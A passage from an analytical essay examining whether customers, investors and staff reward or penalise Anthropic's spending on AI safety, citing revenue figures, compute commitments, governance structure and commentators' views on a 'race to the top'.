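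Other evidence suggests that customers react quickly. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz attributes largely to customers' dislike of several of its models and to an impressive rival from OpenAI. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some businesses have cut back because of how much they were spending. Market positions can also reverse within months. OpenAI's annualized revenue tripled to more than $40 billion by August 2026, but Anthropic's overtook it, rising from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to a reported $65 billion by the end of July, according to Josh You and Lynette Bye's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026). Much of Anthropic's growth was new business, so it doesn't mean that customers left OpenAI.

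Alignment can also win customers. A company that lets an AI agent work in its systems for hours may care more about one disastrous mistake than about the monthly bill. If such a mistake would cost $500,000, a better-aligned model is worth an extra $30,000 a year if the model lowers the yearly chance of the mistake by more than six percentage points.

This argument is strongest for failures that customers notice and that harm the customers themselves. Two models can look equally reliable until one does something rare and harmful, and customers have little reason to pay to prevent harm to other people. Buyers of factory goods had little reason to pay for less smoke either, which is why governments had to regulate it. Market pressure is therefore likely to produce models that follow instructions well, but less likely to produce protection against a catastrophe that has never happened.

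### Investors and staff

Investors can switch to a rival even faster than customers can. A cost of a few percent would not leave Anthropic short of money soon, because it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to Nolan. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) finds that financing is unlikely to be the first limit on the growth of computing at the frontier.

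But the company has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, nearly all of it on compute, and needs its revenue to keep growing to pay for that. A delay that reduced growth would be much more dangerous to it than an equal amount of extra spending, and would quickly put the company behind. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* compares Anthropic's fourfold annual growth with threefold growth at OpenAI. At the fourfold rate, a developer whose investors gave it 5% less money would be two weeks behind its plan, while one that stopped expanding for 90 days would have about 29% less compute than planned.

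Anthropic's shareholders also have little power to make it stop paying for a safety measure. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance their financial interests against the responsible development of AI, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A trust with no financial stake elects most of the board, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Shareholders who object can sell, which would make it more expensive for the company to raise money by issuing shares.

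Researchers might leave for a rival if safety work slowed their own projects or left them fewer computers. Amodei thinks safety work does more to attract researchers than to drive them away. He writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then become "much more interested" in the practice. He calls this a race to the top, and says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

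Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is less convinced. He likes the effect on rivals, but suspects that some candidates cite a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead other companies to overestimate the practice's importance. He writes that Anthropic sometimes accepts a short-term cost to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. He thinks a race to the top still speeds up the race to build more powerful AI, and that even the "top" is far from safe enough. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that a few lightly regulated companies competing for customers and investors are likely to produce the worst outcomes, and notes that the company calling for restraint was winning that competition at the time.

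Constantin reports that Anthropic is transferring more than 100 people to safety work. At $100,000 a month each, close to what TechRadar calculated from the company's accounts, 100 people cost $30 million a quarter, or 0.2% of revenue. Losing the progress they would have made in their old jobs matters more than that expense.
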